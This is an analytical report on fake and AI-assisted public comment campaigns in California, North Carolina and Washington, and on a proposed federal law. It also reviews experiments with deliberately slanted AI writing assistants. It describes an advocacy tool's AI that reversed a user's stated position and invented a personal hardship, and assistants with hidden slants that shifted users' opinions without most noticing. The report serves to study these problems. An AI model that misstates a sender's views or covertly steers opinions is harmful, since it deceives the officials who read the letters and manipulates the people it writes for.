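The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electric models. Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have had to raise the electric share of their sales to 30 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036, and pay a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. Households could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The agency estimated that the cut in smog-forming pollution would save about 2,500 lives.

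The board usually receives a handful of comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 hostile emails about this one. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a syndicated Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them to an advocacy platform called CiviClick. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign, and his firm's tie to the parent company doesn't prove that the gas company did. On June 6 the board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

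Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had already described the campaign in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its "database of advocates" in two rounds, because the agency amended the rules halfway through and agency staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. Klink recalls that the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the 20,000 figure covers both rounds, the first produced about 5,000 emails and the second about 15,000.

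The total is about four emails for every hundred people approached. That seems achievable on an issue that affects household bills, so the rate alone is not evidence of forgery. But according to Klink, CiviClick had guaranteed its results. Like the lead generators of 2017, a firm that has promised a number has a motive to reach it by other means if it can't find enough real supporters.

In the interview, Klink wrongly said that one rule covered air conditioners and that the two rules together would have forced new buildings to go all-electric. If the campaign told residents the same thing, some of them may have sincerely objected to a policy the agency had not proposed. Their emails would then have lacked fidelity even though the residents agreed with every word.

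### How an advocacy platform sends a message

CiviClick's own description on Product Hunt's *CiviClick AI* and the accounts of its campaigns show roughly how such a platform works:

1. The organiser starts with a list of contacts. It may hold the organisation's own members or, as in Southern California, people from the platform's database.
2. The organiser or the platform approaches them by email and other channels with a short case for or against the proposal.
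3. Those who are interested follow a link to a campaign page, read more and enter their contact details in a form.
4. The page supplies a draft message, which the supporter can check. AI tools can help write it, or vary it so that each supporter sends something different.
5. The supporter presses a button, and the platform delivers the message to the officials under the supporter's name.

Someone who completes the last three steps has agreed to send a particular message, much like the people who filled in the form at battleforthenet.com. But an organiser might treat an old sign-up as standing permission and go straight from the list to sending the message, and the official would receive the same email either way.

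CiviClick sells AI tools. According to Futurism, the company advertises an automatic message generator, "auto-randomizing" messages and unlimited subject lines. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted the campaign's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters of other platforms. But after the Los Angeles Times investigation, Clevinger denied to the newspaper and Takemura that the company had used AI in this campaign.

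These statements could all be true, since residents may have typed their own reasons, or software may have shuffled stock phrases without using a language model. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura that the denial was hard to believe and made an investigation more important. The agency examined the emails' language and metadata and found them suspect, but according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, it did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them.

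Much of the coverage has been less careful. GovTech called the comments AI-generated in its headline but acknowledged in the article that it is "not clear how AI was deployed". CiviClick's campaign records could probably settle how AI was used. They could also show whether each person pressed the button to send a comment, which is more important.

### What five replies can support

The agency's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three had no knowledge of it.

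There is no good reason to apply the 60 percent rate (three out of five) to the whole campaign, which would give about 12,000 false emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent.

They were not a random sample, because they chose to answer. A person who learns that a stranger has used their name has a strong reason to reply, while someone who sent a campaign email months ago and forgot about it has very little. That would make forgery look too common. On the other hand, invented people cannot reply at all, and some real victims may have taken an unexpected message from a government security team for a scam. That would make it look too rare. If f is the proportion of false emails among the 167 people who stayed silent, the proportion among all 172 is

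$$\frac{3 + 167f}{172}$$

which could be anything from 1.7 percent, if all the silent people wrote their emails, to 98.8 percent, if none did.

At the low end of that range, the three denials are accurate and the rest of the 172 emails are genuine. If staff picked those 172 at random, the whole batch would still contain at least 70 or so false emails, allowing for chance. If staff picked the emails that looked most suspicious, the true number could be lower. The replies are therefore decent evidence that some people's names appeared without their consent, but almost no evidence of how many.

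Two other oddities weakly support the same conclusion. Several emails that appeared to come from different people shared one CiviClick address, but a platform that sends messages for its users might well send them all from its own address. Another email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Either nobody who understood the rule had read that email, or a real resident was confused about who Nastri was.

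At the same response rate, the agency would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* describes a search tool, published by campaigners for the rules, that residents can use to look for comments in their names. The tool may well turn up more victims, but it can't measure how common they are, because people who did send an email have no reason to report it.

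### Other pressures on the board

Klink credits CiviClick with "the ultimate difference" in the result, but the quote comes from a sponsored article promoting the platform's success. People inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which is better evidence because they were not promoting the platform. One changed vote would have tied the vote at six to six, so the emails would not have needed to persuade many members.

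But the members faced several pressures. The day before the vote, Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor, threatened to sue if they passed the rules. LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan* reports that some members cited the threat as a reason to vote no. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents were worried about costs.

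Klink defends the emails as part of a wider effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Klink says the agency had explained the costs badly and CiviClick made it easy for residents to object. Those governments and groups did exist, though Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged local officials to object and had spread misleading information about the rules. Klink's defence shows that the opposition was not wholly invented, but it does not address the denials of the three people who said they had not written.

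With so many pressures and such a close vote, I doubt that anyone could show what decided it.

In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun as of that month. A June article in Planning Magazine mentions calls for an investigation but no result, and reports that the agency was considering human verification for every comment.

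### North Carolina and the Bay Area

A CiviClick campaign in North Carolina shows how vague "consent" can be. In July 2025, Forsyth County commissioners began receiving near-identical emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by the energy company Williams. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that one commissioner counted 1,000 to 1,500 of them, including one from an address that began with "sexdemon". Two commissioners wrote back to some of the senders, who didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

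A Williams spokesperson maintained that residents had completed the steps on a web page themselves and that some might have forgotten. Forgetting could explain a few denials, but the board's chair recalled constituents who did not know what the pipeline company was. Another Williams employee told the commissioners that senders had opted in on a "holistic basis of energy infrastructure". Agreeing that energy infrastructure is good does not mean agreeing to send an email about 24 miles of pipe. The commissioners later voted unanimously to raise safety and environmental concerns about the project. One commissioner thought the sloppy emails had not caused that result but had not helped either.

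Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone" and is only a conduit. In the sponsored interview about Southern California, Clevinger had said that "we conducted aggressive omni-channel outreach" to the company's own database. The company may have worked differently for different clients. But when it supplies the contacts and does the outreach, it can hardly deny responsibility for whether those people agreed.

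The evidence from the San Francisco Bay Area is stronger. A business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email members of the regional air district's board. A watchdog obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 had been sent without the named person's consent, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). That is about 12 percent of the 85, and it is a minimum, unlike the 60 percent in Southern California. Speak4 also advertises AI features, but the denials show only that names were used without consent, not that AI wrote the emails. The emails also demanded economic impact studies that the law already requires the district to carry out, so they may have misinformed even the people who agreed to send them.

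### Record sign-ins against Washington's income tax

The dispute in Washington State was about names and totals and involved hardly any text. Senate Bill 6346 proposed a 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million, in a state whose voters had repeatedly rejected income taxes. When a legislative committee holds a hearing on a bill, anyone can "sign in" online as pro or con without testifying, and nobody appears to check that the details they enter are true. The sign-in form requests a name, an address, contact information, a position and optional written testimony, according to the Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026).

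This registry usually carries little formal weight, according to The Burner Seattle, but both parties treated it as important in February 2026. Republicans urged people to sign in and then cited the totals as proof that the bill was unpopular. KVI (2026), a talk-radio station's website, reports 61,359 sign-ins against the bill for the Senate hearing and 115,028 for the House hearing. The previous record for any bill was about 40,000. The two totals can't be added to count opponents, since many people presumably signed in for both hearings.

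Then supporters of the tax began to find their own names among its opponents. State Senator Victoria Hunt, a co-sponsor of the bill, was listed twice as an opponent. Adam Glickman, an officer of a union that backed the tax, was listed as having signed in against it at 4:32 a.m., when he was asleep at home. Invest in Washington Now, a group campaigning for the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 such cases over one weekend and found tens of thousands of duplicates. Let's Go Washington, which campaigned against the tax, responded with its own check of the lists.

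| | Senate hearing | House hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Con sign-ins | 61,359 | 115,028 |
| Duplicates alleged by Invest in Washington Now | 15,573 | 22,251 |
| Signers whom Let's Go Washington says it verified | 53,430 | 101,062 |

The group counted duplicates before sign-ins for the House hearing had closed. The Senate figures look incompatible, because removing 15,573 duplicates would leave only 45,786 people. But if the group counted both entries in each matching pair, only about 7,800 entries would be surplus, close to the 7,929 that Let's Go Washington did not verify. This is a guess, because KVI doesn't explain how Let's Go Washington verified people.

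Duplicates are also ambiguous. Two entries under one name may come from a script, from two people who share that name, or from one person who wasn't sure the first attempt had worked.

### Evidence that most opponents were real

Republican legislators acknowledged a problem but did not accept that it explained the totals. Senator John Braun said duplicates were a small percentage and appeared on both sides. Representative Ed Orcutt agreed in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* that some people had "taken advantage of the system" but counted 100,000 unique individuals among the opponents. Citizen Portal's automated summary of a Republican news conference gives a similar figure, just over 100,000, based on the number of different email addresses among con entries.

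Different email addresses are only limited evidence that comments came from different people, since the student who filed 7.7 million net neutrality comments also used many addresses. Removing duplicates doesn't eliminate impersonation either, because a single submission forged in a union officer's name looks unique.

The sign-in totals are more persuasive. The day before the House hearing, KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed millionaire's tax look unpopular* reported more than 100,000 con entries and fewer than 10,000 marked pro or "other". Subtracting all 22,251 alleged duplicates from the con side would still leave almost 78,000. Removing forged entries would reverse that lead only if forgery were far more common than the confirmed cases suggest.

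Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a blog analysis of 123,289 sign-in records, reached a similar conclusion by counting distinct names. After excluding names that appeared only overnight, it counted about 90,000 opponents and 9,100 supporters. It also found a suspicious burst of 934 supporting entries between 1 and 6 a.m. on February 20, which arrived at a steady rate of almost 190 an hour with no repeated names.

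The blog treats it as a further warning sign that 807 of those 934 names never appeared in the daytime. In its simulation, most overnight names also appeared in the daytime, because it drew names at random from everyone who had signed in as pro, and most of those people had signed in by day. But someone who signs in only once, at two in the morning, will not be in the daytime records unless they share a name with somebody who is. The same objection applies to the roughly 2,800 overnight names that the blog removed from the con side. The burst is still odd and needs explaining as much as the false con entries do. However, Hunt, Glickman and others have confirmed false entries on the con side, while the only evidence on the pro side is a pattern in the data.

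Later events confirmed that the opposition was large, though far from ten to one. The legislature passed the tax, and the governor signed it in March. By July, opponents had gathered more than 500,000 signatures for a repeal measure, nearly double the number needed (Cornfield, 2026, *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot*). In November, 58.1 percent of the votes counted on election night were for keeping the tax (OPB, 2026, *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns*), and repeal backers soon conceded.

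By that count, about 42 percent of voters wanted to repeal a tax that some 90 percent of sign-ins had opposed. The gap doesn't mean that the sign-ins were fake, since people sign in when they care enough or when a campaign prompts them, and opponents had campaigned hard for sign-ins. Opinions may also have changed in the nine months between the sign-ins and the vote, when the campaign to keep the tax raised more than three times as much as the repeal campaign. But Brian Heywood, the founder of Let's Go Washington, was wrong to present the sign-ins as proof of "the most unpopular bill in history".

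### Whether AI was involved in Washington

A subheading in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) describes the campaign as apparently the first "driven by an artificial intelligence-backed system". The impersonation of a senator and union leaders, described in the article, is evidence of false names, not of AI use. A sign-in need not contain an argument or personal story, so there may be nothing for a language model to write. Someone with a list of names could fill in the form by hand, or faster with a short script.

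There is some evidence of automation. GeekWire reports that Invest in Washington Now found many duplicate names entered within seconds of each other. Republicans said that the legislature blocks bots, and the form does have a CAPTCHA, but according to the blog analysis, commercial services charge $1 to $3 per thousand submissions to have people solve CAPTCHAs. A script or low-paid workers could therefore have submitted the false entries. An AI agent could have too, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

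The legislature's records might settle this if they include the internet addresses the entries came from. The House's chief clerk began an investigation in February and promised improvements to the system, and the House told the attorney general's office about the problem. Neither office appears to have published findings since, so it remains unclear who made the false entries and how many there were.

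### Forged names and false accusations of automation

April Berg, who chaired the House committee, told those responsible that they had "called into question every sign in on this bill". Washington State House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire’s Tax* (2026) puts the possible number of fraudulent or duplicate entries in the tens of thousands. Staff could not tell a forged entry from a real one by looking at it, so Berg was right that any entry could be doubted, but that does not make the total equally doubtful. Nearly 200 people had complained to the committee. If there were 50 forgeries for every complaint, there would be about 10,000 forgeries, less than a tenth of the con sign-ins for the House hearing.

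Republicans had already accused supporters of the tax of dismissing the first 61,000 opponents as bots. *Sign In to Oppose the Income Tax...Again!* (2026), a bulletin from Senate Republicans, told readers that "those were real people, just like you" and asked them to sign in again. The bulletin was mostly right that the opponents were real people, but it gives no example of a Democrat calling them bots, and the party had an obvious interest in making its voters feel insulted.

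Forgery and false accusations of automation do different kinds of damage. A forged entry puts a position on the public record for someone who may hold the opposite view, and it misleads officials who rely on the count. Hunt could call a press conference, but most people would never learn that their names were on the list. A false accusation affects people, possibly tens of thousands of them, who did what the legislature had invited them to do and have no easy way to prove that they exist. The bill's emergency clause also ruled out a referendum, so signing in was one of the few formal ways they had to object before it passed.

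Dismissing everyone on one side because of a few forgeries would also make sabotage easy, since the other side could submit the forgeries itself. Someone signed in a sponsor of the bill as an opponent. People were very likely to notice that name, so it was an odd choice for anyone trying to inflate the count undetected. It may have been a prank, a careless script or an attempt to embarrass either side.

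Whether counting forged comments or dismissing real ones does more harm depends on how much officials rely on the numbers. In Southern California, a few thousand forged emails could have mattered to a board that rarely receives ten comments and split seven to five. In Washington, the bill passed anyway, so the forgeries probably changed little. Dismissing the sign-ins, however, would have meant ignoring a view that about two in five voters later supported at the polls. At least two of the people who sent the 20,000 emails in California were real, so calling the whole batch AI-generated would treat those two as fake.

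## A letter tool that reversed its user's message, and how AI drafts shape opinions

Rachel Antell, a documentary researcher, used a campaign's letter tool to thank California's attorney general for trying to block a media merger. The tool produced a letter asking him to drop his opposition, as she recounts in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (2026). Antell saw the letter before it went out, but most of the people who complained in Southern California and Washington State had never seen the messages that carried their names.

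### Fourteen words to the attorney general

The merger was Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, another owner of film studios and television channels. Attorney General Rob Bonta led a coalition of 12 attorneys general who sued to stop it in July 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026). In August, a new nonprofit, Neighbors for Strong Communities, texted Californians asking them to write to Bonta in support of the merger. The texts warned of thousands of lost jobs because Paramount's chief executive had reportedly threatened to move the studio out of the state. The group would not name its donors but said it ran the campaign independently of Paramount, according to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026).

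Antell describes what happened on August 20 in this order:

1. She opened the group's website, which offered help with a letter to Bonta and suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet.
2. She entered a 14-word message that read "Thank you AG Bonta for working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs", and took a screenshot.
3. A notice told her that the site was "using what you shared to prepare a personalized message".
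4. Moments later a draft arrived in her email account, signed with her name, email address and ZIP code. It included the sentence "I remember a time when finding consistent work felt impossible" and ended by urging Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger.
5. All she had left to do was press Send.

Antell could choose not to send the text, and she acknowledges that the site let people review their messages first. It is less clear whether the tool was meant to let them change the wording, though people can usually edit a draft in their own email account. Anyone who read this draft would have caught the problem at once, but people do not always read closely. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, volunteers acting as legislators' staff sent about a quarter of GPT-3's full drafts unchanged.

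This is one person's account, and Antell is not neutral, since she was among more than 5,600 people who signed an open letter against the merger. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) repeated her story and reprinted a screenshot without testing the tool. The Intercept's article covered the group but not the letter.

The best corroboration is the group's reply, although it is known only through the parts that Antell quotes in *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (2026). Tanner Kelly, the group's spokesperson, also founded Influent, the company whose software produced the letters. Kelly told Antell by email that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards against "inventing or inferring personal details". The group would be unlikely to have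 replied this way if it thought she had made the story up.

Kelly also objected that Antell had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given a contrary answer to see how the system would react. The objection is fair in that few opponents of the merger would ask this group for help, so reversals would be rare. It does not excuse the invented memory, which the tool could just as easily have written for a supporter. A supporter would also have less reason to read the draft carefully, because it would reach the conclusion they expected. The new safeguards, as Antell quotes them, cover invented details but not reversed positions.

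The tool had closed by September 10. Kelly said thousands of Californians had taken part, and nobody outside the group knows how many of their letters contained invented material. Antell asked the group to audit the earlier letters and advise participants to check theirs, but found no such notice to participants on its website.

She also reports a complaint from Knoxville, Tennessee, where the same group had campaigned to keep surveillance cameras. A resident alleged on Facebook that the website wrote a message for people whose answers favoured the cameras and sent it straight to the county commission, but gave opponents and undecided people no way to send one. If that is accurate, the tool stated the supporters' positions correctly but sent their messages without asking them.

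On September 21 Bonta settled the lawsuit in exchange for new commitments from Paramount. The settlement cleared the way for the merger, as Grantham-Philips and Sisak (2026) report in *States settle suit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle for $81B deal*. No evidence connects the settlement to the letters.

### Four kinds of fidelity failure

A draft can misstate its sender's views or knowledge in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that a baker asks an assistant for a letter to the town council and types: "I'm a bit worried that the new parking charge will put off people who stop for bread before work. Could it start at nine instead of seven?" The draft could go wrong in four ways:

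- It reverses her position, by thanking the council for the charge and asking it to keep the seven o'clock start.
- It adds an argument, by claiming that drivers hunting for free spaces will pollute the side streets. She had not thought about pollution.
- It invents a personal fact, by mentioning an employee she has already had to let go.
- It changes the strength or tone, by calling her "deeply alarmed" and the charge "a devastating blow".

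Antell's draft reversed her position and invented a personal fact. The reversal was more shocking, but the invented fact may be more dangerous in ordinary use. Unlike the baker, the council doesn't know whether she has let anyone go, and this kind of personal detail makes officials take a letter seriously.

Changes in tone are harder to judge, because nearly any edit causes them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion as a difference in how readers perceive the writer and the writer's opinions, not as a change in the text itself. By that standard, an assistant may change "a bit worried" to "somewhat concerned", because the council would read both the same way, but not to "deeply alarmed", which would mislead the council. The politer messages that Zhang and Nie showed to Chinese civil servants would mostly pass, because the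 politeness barely changed how urgent the problems seemed.

Arguments added by the assistant raise a different problem. The baker might read the sentence about pollution, decide it is true, and leave it in. The letter then states what she thinks, although she didn't think it before reading the draft. The council may still take it for something she noticed at work. How much this matters depends on how readily people adopt opinions an assistant suggests.

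### Experiments with slanted writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing the tab key. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society in one group (508 people) and bad for it in the other (491). Early versions had tended to drift towards the writer's own opinion, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

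Another 500 people then judged what each sentence argued. In the control group, 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. Both ratios come from a logistic regression, so they probably compare odds rather than percentages. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28 percent to about 44 percent, not 57 percent.

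Jakesch and colleagues also scored each post from −1, for entirely critical, to 1, for entirely favourable. Each assistant moved the average by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation, in its own direction. The control group averaged roughly −0.1, so the favourable assistant turned a slightly critical average into a favourable one. An official who read only the posts would have misjudged the balance of opinion.

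Haste explains part of this. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the AI, so most did not simply accept one suggestion after another.

The participants' opinions also shifted, though by less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group, which had no assistant. On the full scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the opposite direction. Because the two assistants differed only in their slant, these opposite shifts must be due to the slant rather than to simply having an assistant.

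Few participants noticed it. Among those whose view matched the assistant's suggestions, 10 percent said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those whose view the suggestions opposed.

The 2023 study asked people about their original opinions only after they had used the assistant, and it could not separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading new arguments. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, addressed both weaknesses in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the paper in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

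In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. A control group wrote alone, another group received suggestions in favour of testing from GPT-3.5, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. The suggestions moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with the control group, and had a stronger effect than the list. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. These participants were not a random group, but they were probably more opposed to testing than the rest, so this difference should have hidden an effect rather than created one.

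The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with the assistant, this time based on GPT-4, moved towards its slant, while the control group's did not move.

Some participants in the second experiment were warned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others were told right after. Neither measure reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

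Warnings seem to work better against a chatbot that argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of a misconception about economic policy. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and this made it less persuasive. Unlike Williams-Ceci's warning, this one named a political opponent and came before an open argument. People can discount an argument when they know someone is trying to persuade them, but it is probably harder to discount suggested text that completes their own sentence.

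*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how people can keep control of each sentence and still end up with a different opinion. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a slanted assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but its explanation fits the case of the baker, who agreed with the point about pollution and never saw, for example, the argument that the charge would free up spaces for her customers.

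These results apply to letters only with some adjustment. The researchers deliberately made their assistants strongly slanted, so the experiments show what such a tool can do, not what an ordinary assistant usually does. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, and the shift may fade. They tested suggestions that appear while someone types, whereas Antell's tool wrote the whole letter. Reading a finished letter is perhaps closer to reading the list of arguments, which moved opinion less. A full draft therefore probably affects the sender's beliefs less than autocomplete does, but affects what the official reads much more.

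People who use a campaign's tool usually agree with the campaign already, so the tool is unlikely to change many opinions. The risk of swaying someone is greater when an undecided person asks a general-purpose assistant for help writing, because they may not expect it to favour either side.

### When many people use the same assistant

Even an assistant with no political slant can make different people's letters more alike. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions tended to produce shorter, more predictable texts with more stock phrases. Change.org petitions also became more alike after the site introduced its AI tool. They became longer, though, presumably because the tool wrote whole drafts instead of suggesting the next few words. There is little evidence on letters to officials.

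This is compatible with the complaint from tax officials that AI words every comment differently, because letters can differ in wording and still give the same reasons in the same order. Officials must then read each letter, but they learn little from most of them.

Imagine that 500 islanders write to their representative about a plan to cancel the last ferry of the evening. Most of them type only "please don't cancel the late ferry" and have an AI assistant write the rest. It gives nearly all of them a paragraph about the local economy and another about elderly residents. Three are nurses who take that ferry home from the hospital, but they don't mention it because the draft already looks complete. The representative learns that 500 people want to keep the ferry, but she also comes to believe that they are mainly worried about the economy, which was the assistant's guess. She never hears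 about the nurses.

Tone suffers in a similar way. If people write independently, one writer's habit of exaggerating tends to cancel out another's understatement, so the average tone of many letters is a reasonable guide to how urgent the problem feels. An assistant's habits do not cancel out, because they are in every letter. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n letters have an average correlation of ρ in their tone because of the shared assistant, they carry as much information about the true average as

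$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent letters. With 500 letters and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 19. A million letters would be worth barely more, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20. The formula does not apply to a count of who wants the ferry, provided that the drafts get each person's position right.

A political slant in a widely used assistant would spread in the same way. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model used by many people could shift a whole population's position on a policy.

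### How a personal letter differs from a form letter

A form letter also supplies both the position and the words, and the birdwatching club whose 4,000 members all sent the same paragraph about wetlands did nothing wrong. Form letters are one-sided too, and Neighbors for Strong Communities could fairly say that no campaign has to help its opponents write to the attorney general.

But someone who sends a form letter sees a fixed text and can decide whether to send it, while Antell's tool asked for her own words and told her it was using them. Officials can also recognize a form letter. When staff receive identical copies, they know that many people agreed to a statement somebody else wrote, so they can count the senders without assuming that each one thought of the arguments. When a letter is in the first person and has its own wording, they may assume that the sender did.

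Companies that sell advocacy software know this impression is valuable. CiviClick's *Winning at the Statehouse* tells trade associations that legislators' staff read letters in a constituent's own words, flag them for the member and sometimes call the writer back. Legisletter's *For Nonprofits* says supporters can review an "AI-personalized letter" and send it with one click, and calls the result "Real constituent mail". Quorum, another vendor, predicts that AI will produce hundreds of versions of a message to suit a particular official's history and priorities. The differences between those letters would reflect the official more than the senders.

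Personalised letters can be more faithful than form letters. CiviClick describes software that asks business owners how long they have worked in their industry, how many people they employ and how a bill would affect their next year. If they answer truthfully and the draft sticks to their answers, the official learns details that a form letter could not include.

Problems start when the sender gives the software no personal details. A personal letter is supposed to include an individual experience, which a form letter usually leaves out because it has to be true of everyone who signs it. Antell's 14 words did not mention any hardship, although the form had asked for it, and the tool probably made up a memory to fill the gap.

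Mistakes in personalised letters are also harder for outsiders to find. A false claim in a form letter appears in every copy, so one journalist or opponent can expose it for all 4,000 senders. The false memory in Antell's draft appeared only under her name, and only she could have known it was false.

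## The Comment Integrity and Management Act and existing law

The Comment Integrity and Management Act, now before Congress as H.R. 9643, would cover comments on rules that federal agencies propose. It would not apply to letters to members of Congress, Antell's letter to a state attorney general, the emails in Southern California or the sign-ins in Washington State. Agencies would have to check that a human submits each comment and label mass comments, but they could not determine from either step whether AI had drafted a comment.

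Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the bill on July 13, 2026. His office presents it as a response to people who use AI and automated tools to flood agencies with computer-generated comments. On July 22, the House Oversight Committee approved a replacement text from its chairman, James Comer.

### What the amended bill requires

Comer's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), gives duties to agencies, to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and to GAO:

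| Who | Duty | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Issue guidance on carrying out the law | 240 days |
| Agencies | Adopt a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments | 1 year |
| Agencies | Update their websites and systems to comply | 18 months |
| GAO | Report on how to identify computer-generated comments, how common they are and what effect they have | 2 years |

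Once the systems are ready, an agency must verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human is submitting each electronic comment. It must also decide, where practicable, whether the comment is part of a mass campaign, and label the public copy if it is.

The first of these duties would change little on Regulations.gov, the main federal site. The site was already using a CAPTCHA test when Richard Revesz described the government's defences in November 2024. Revesz was then head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews regulations. The duty would matter more for agencies with their own comment systems.

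A check at submission tests whether a human submitted the comment, but it doesn't show who drafted it. A beekeeper who asks an AI assistant to write a comment on a pesticide rule and then pastes it into the form herself would correctly pass. If she wrote every word herself but had a script file the comment, she would correctly fail, because no human submitted it.

The bill doesn't specify what agencies should do with a comment that fails. It also doesn't define "submission", which matters now that some assistants can fill in web forms. If the beekeeper approves a final text and her assistant clicks the submit button, it is unclear whether she or the software submitted it.

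The deadlines are in an awkward order. If OMB takes all 240 days, agencies will have about four months left to write their policies. GAO's advice on how to identify the computer-generated comments those policies cover may not arrive for up to another year. OMB's guidance might help sooner, but the topics the bill lists for it include identifying mass comments, not computer-generated ones.

The bill has no provision on falsely attributed comments, and a contractor's employee could still pass the human check under a stranger's name. The check would have hindered the student who sent 7.7 million comments in 2017, though he could have paid a service to solve such tests.

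### From a voice vote to a party-line split

An almost identical bill passed the House in 2024 with support from both parties. CongressDocket's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) reports that the Oversight Committee approved it 31 to 9 in March, the House passed it by voice vote on May 6, and a Senate committee replaced all of its text and sent it to the full Senate in December. The full Senate didn't vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

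The first section after the title in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024) concerns a report, which may mean the senators wanted to study the problem before giving agencies new duties.

The 2026 committee vote was 24 to 19. According to Legis1, only Republicans voted in favour and only Democrats voted against. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no action after the July 22 vote, and this bill will lapse too if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

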